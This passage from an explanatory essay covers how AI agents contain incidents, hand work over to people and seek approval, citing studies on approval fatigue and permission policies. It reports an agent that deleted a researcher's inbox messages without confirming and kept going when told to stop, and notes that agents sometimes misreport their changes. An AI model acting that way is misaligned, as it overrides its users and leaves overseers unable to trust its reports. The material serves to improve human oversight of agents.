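Suppose the agent can contain the earlier incident for a one-off $500, which reduces the loss from $100 to $20 a minute. Containing the damage and waiting 30 minutes for a person costs $500 + $600 = $1,100. Calling the person without containing it costs $3,000, and trying the repair first costs $1,760 on average. Containment also raises the minimum chance of success that justifies a later repair from 0.53 to 0.84, because a fast repair now saves less money. The agent's 0.74 chance of success therefore no longer justifies an attempt.

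Containment can do harm too, as when AWS's load balancers removed healthy machines. A good containment action should be easy to reverse, have a known limit on the harm it can do, and work even if the diagnosis is wrong. Making a database read-only usually meets these conditions, but restarting it may not, because it may not start again.

Stopping in the middle of a step can also be dangerous. If an agent has moved half of a customer's records to a new server, it may be safer to finish the move or reverse it than to leave the records split. The agent's plan should mark the points at which it can safely stop.

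People also need a way to stop an agent without relying on it to follow instructions, such as cutting off its access. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued when told to stop.

### What a good handover contains

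The person who takes over needs to know how much harm there has been and whether it is still growing, what the agent has done, what is still recoverable, and what nobody should touch. Suppose an agent has been dealing with a shop website whose new version deletes customers' orders. Its handover might read:

> The new version began deleting orders at 14:02, and 312 are missing. The agent made the order database read-only at 14:09. No more orders have disappeared, but customers can't place new ones. At 14:06 the agent began rolling back the six web servers. Three now run the old version, one failed to start, and two still run the new version. No rollback is in progress. The database's change log still contains the missing orders, but the system will overwrite them at about 20:00, so someone needs to copy the log before then. Until it is copied, nobody should restart the database or restore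 last night's backup over it. The database should stay read-only while any server runs the new version. The agent doesn't know whether customers paid for the missing orders, or why the fourth server failed.

The times matter because some effects of the agent's actions may not have reached the dashboard yet. The engineer needs the deadline to decide what to do first, and the warnings to avoid two obvious repairs that could destroy the missing orders. The note also separates what the agent knows from what it doesn't. It should come with a full log recorded by separate software, because agents sometimes report changes they haven't made or leave out harm they have done.

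In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how to present this kind of information. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers could recognize some of the violations only if they knew the earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share.

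People who saw an ordinary approval request approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the user's instructions and a full chronological log approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts condensed into a short statement of the action's overall effect, with links to the relevant log entries, and approved 24.2%. The drop from 55% to 32.5% is large, but the further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance.

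The study tested approvals rather than incident handovers, but its design principles suit both. The interface repeats the user's original instruction word for word, takes the details of the action from the record instead of the agent's description, and states the combined consequence of the relevant steps. It also links each claim to its evidence and shows where evidence is missing. For a repair, the original instruction might be "restore service without losing any orders". Seeing it would remind the engineer not to restore last night's backup, which would lose the orders placed since then.

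### Do people still pay attention?

Asking people more often may make their answers less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

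A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, testers failed to reject about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

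Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If so, an agent that treated past approvals as permission to ask less often would be learning from its users' inattention.

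If reviewers catch only 5% of bad repairs, asking them is hardly worth the delay. In the earlier example, the repair fails 26% of the time and adds $3,000 of harm when it fails. Review would then prevent 0.05 × 0.26 × $3,000 = $39 of harm on average, less than half a minute of downtime costs.

Asking the user less often doesn't always help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid certain kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions the agent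 asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

What people have to decide also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. A handover like the one for the shop has a further advantage over a permission request, because it has no "approve" button and the engineer has to choose what happens next.

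Even an alert user will find it hard to judge a request that shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action, which is the most useful thing to know before approving a repair.

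Agents can also avoid many requests by taking reversible actions within strict limits. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Automatic checks can handle most of the remaining requests, but it isn't clear that they can replace people for the most serious ones. In the test with 1,053 testers, people caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and those include many of the repairs discussed here. For that advice to work, reviewers have to do much better than the testers did. A company can test its own engineers by occasionally sending them dangerous-looking requests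 that can't run and counting how many they reject.
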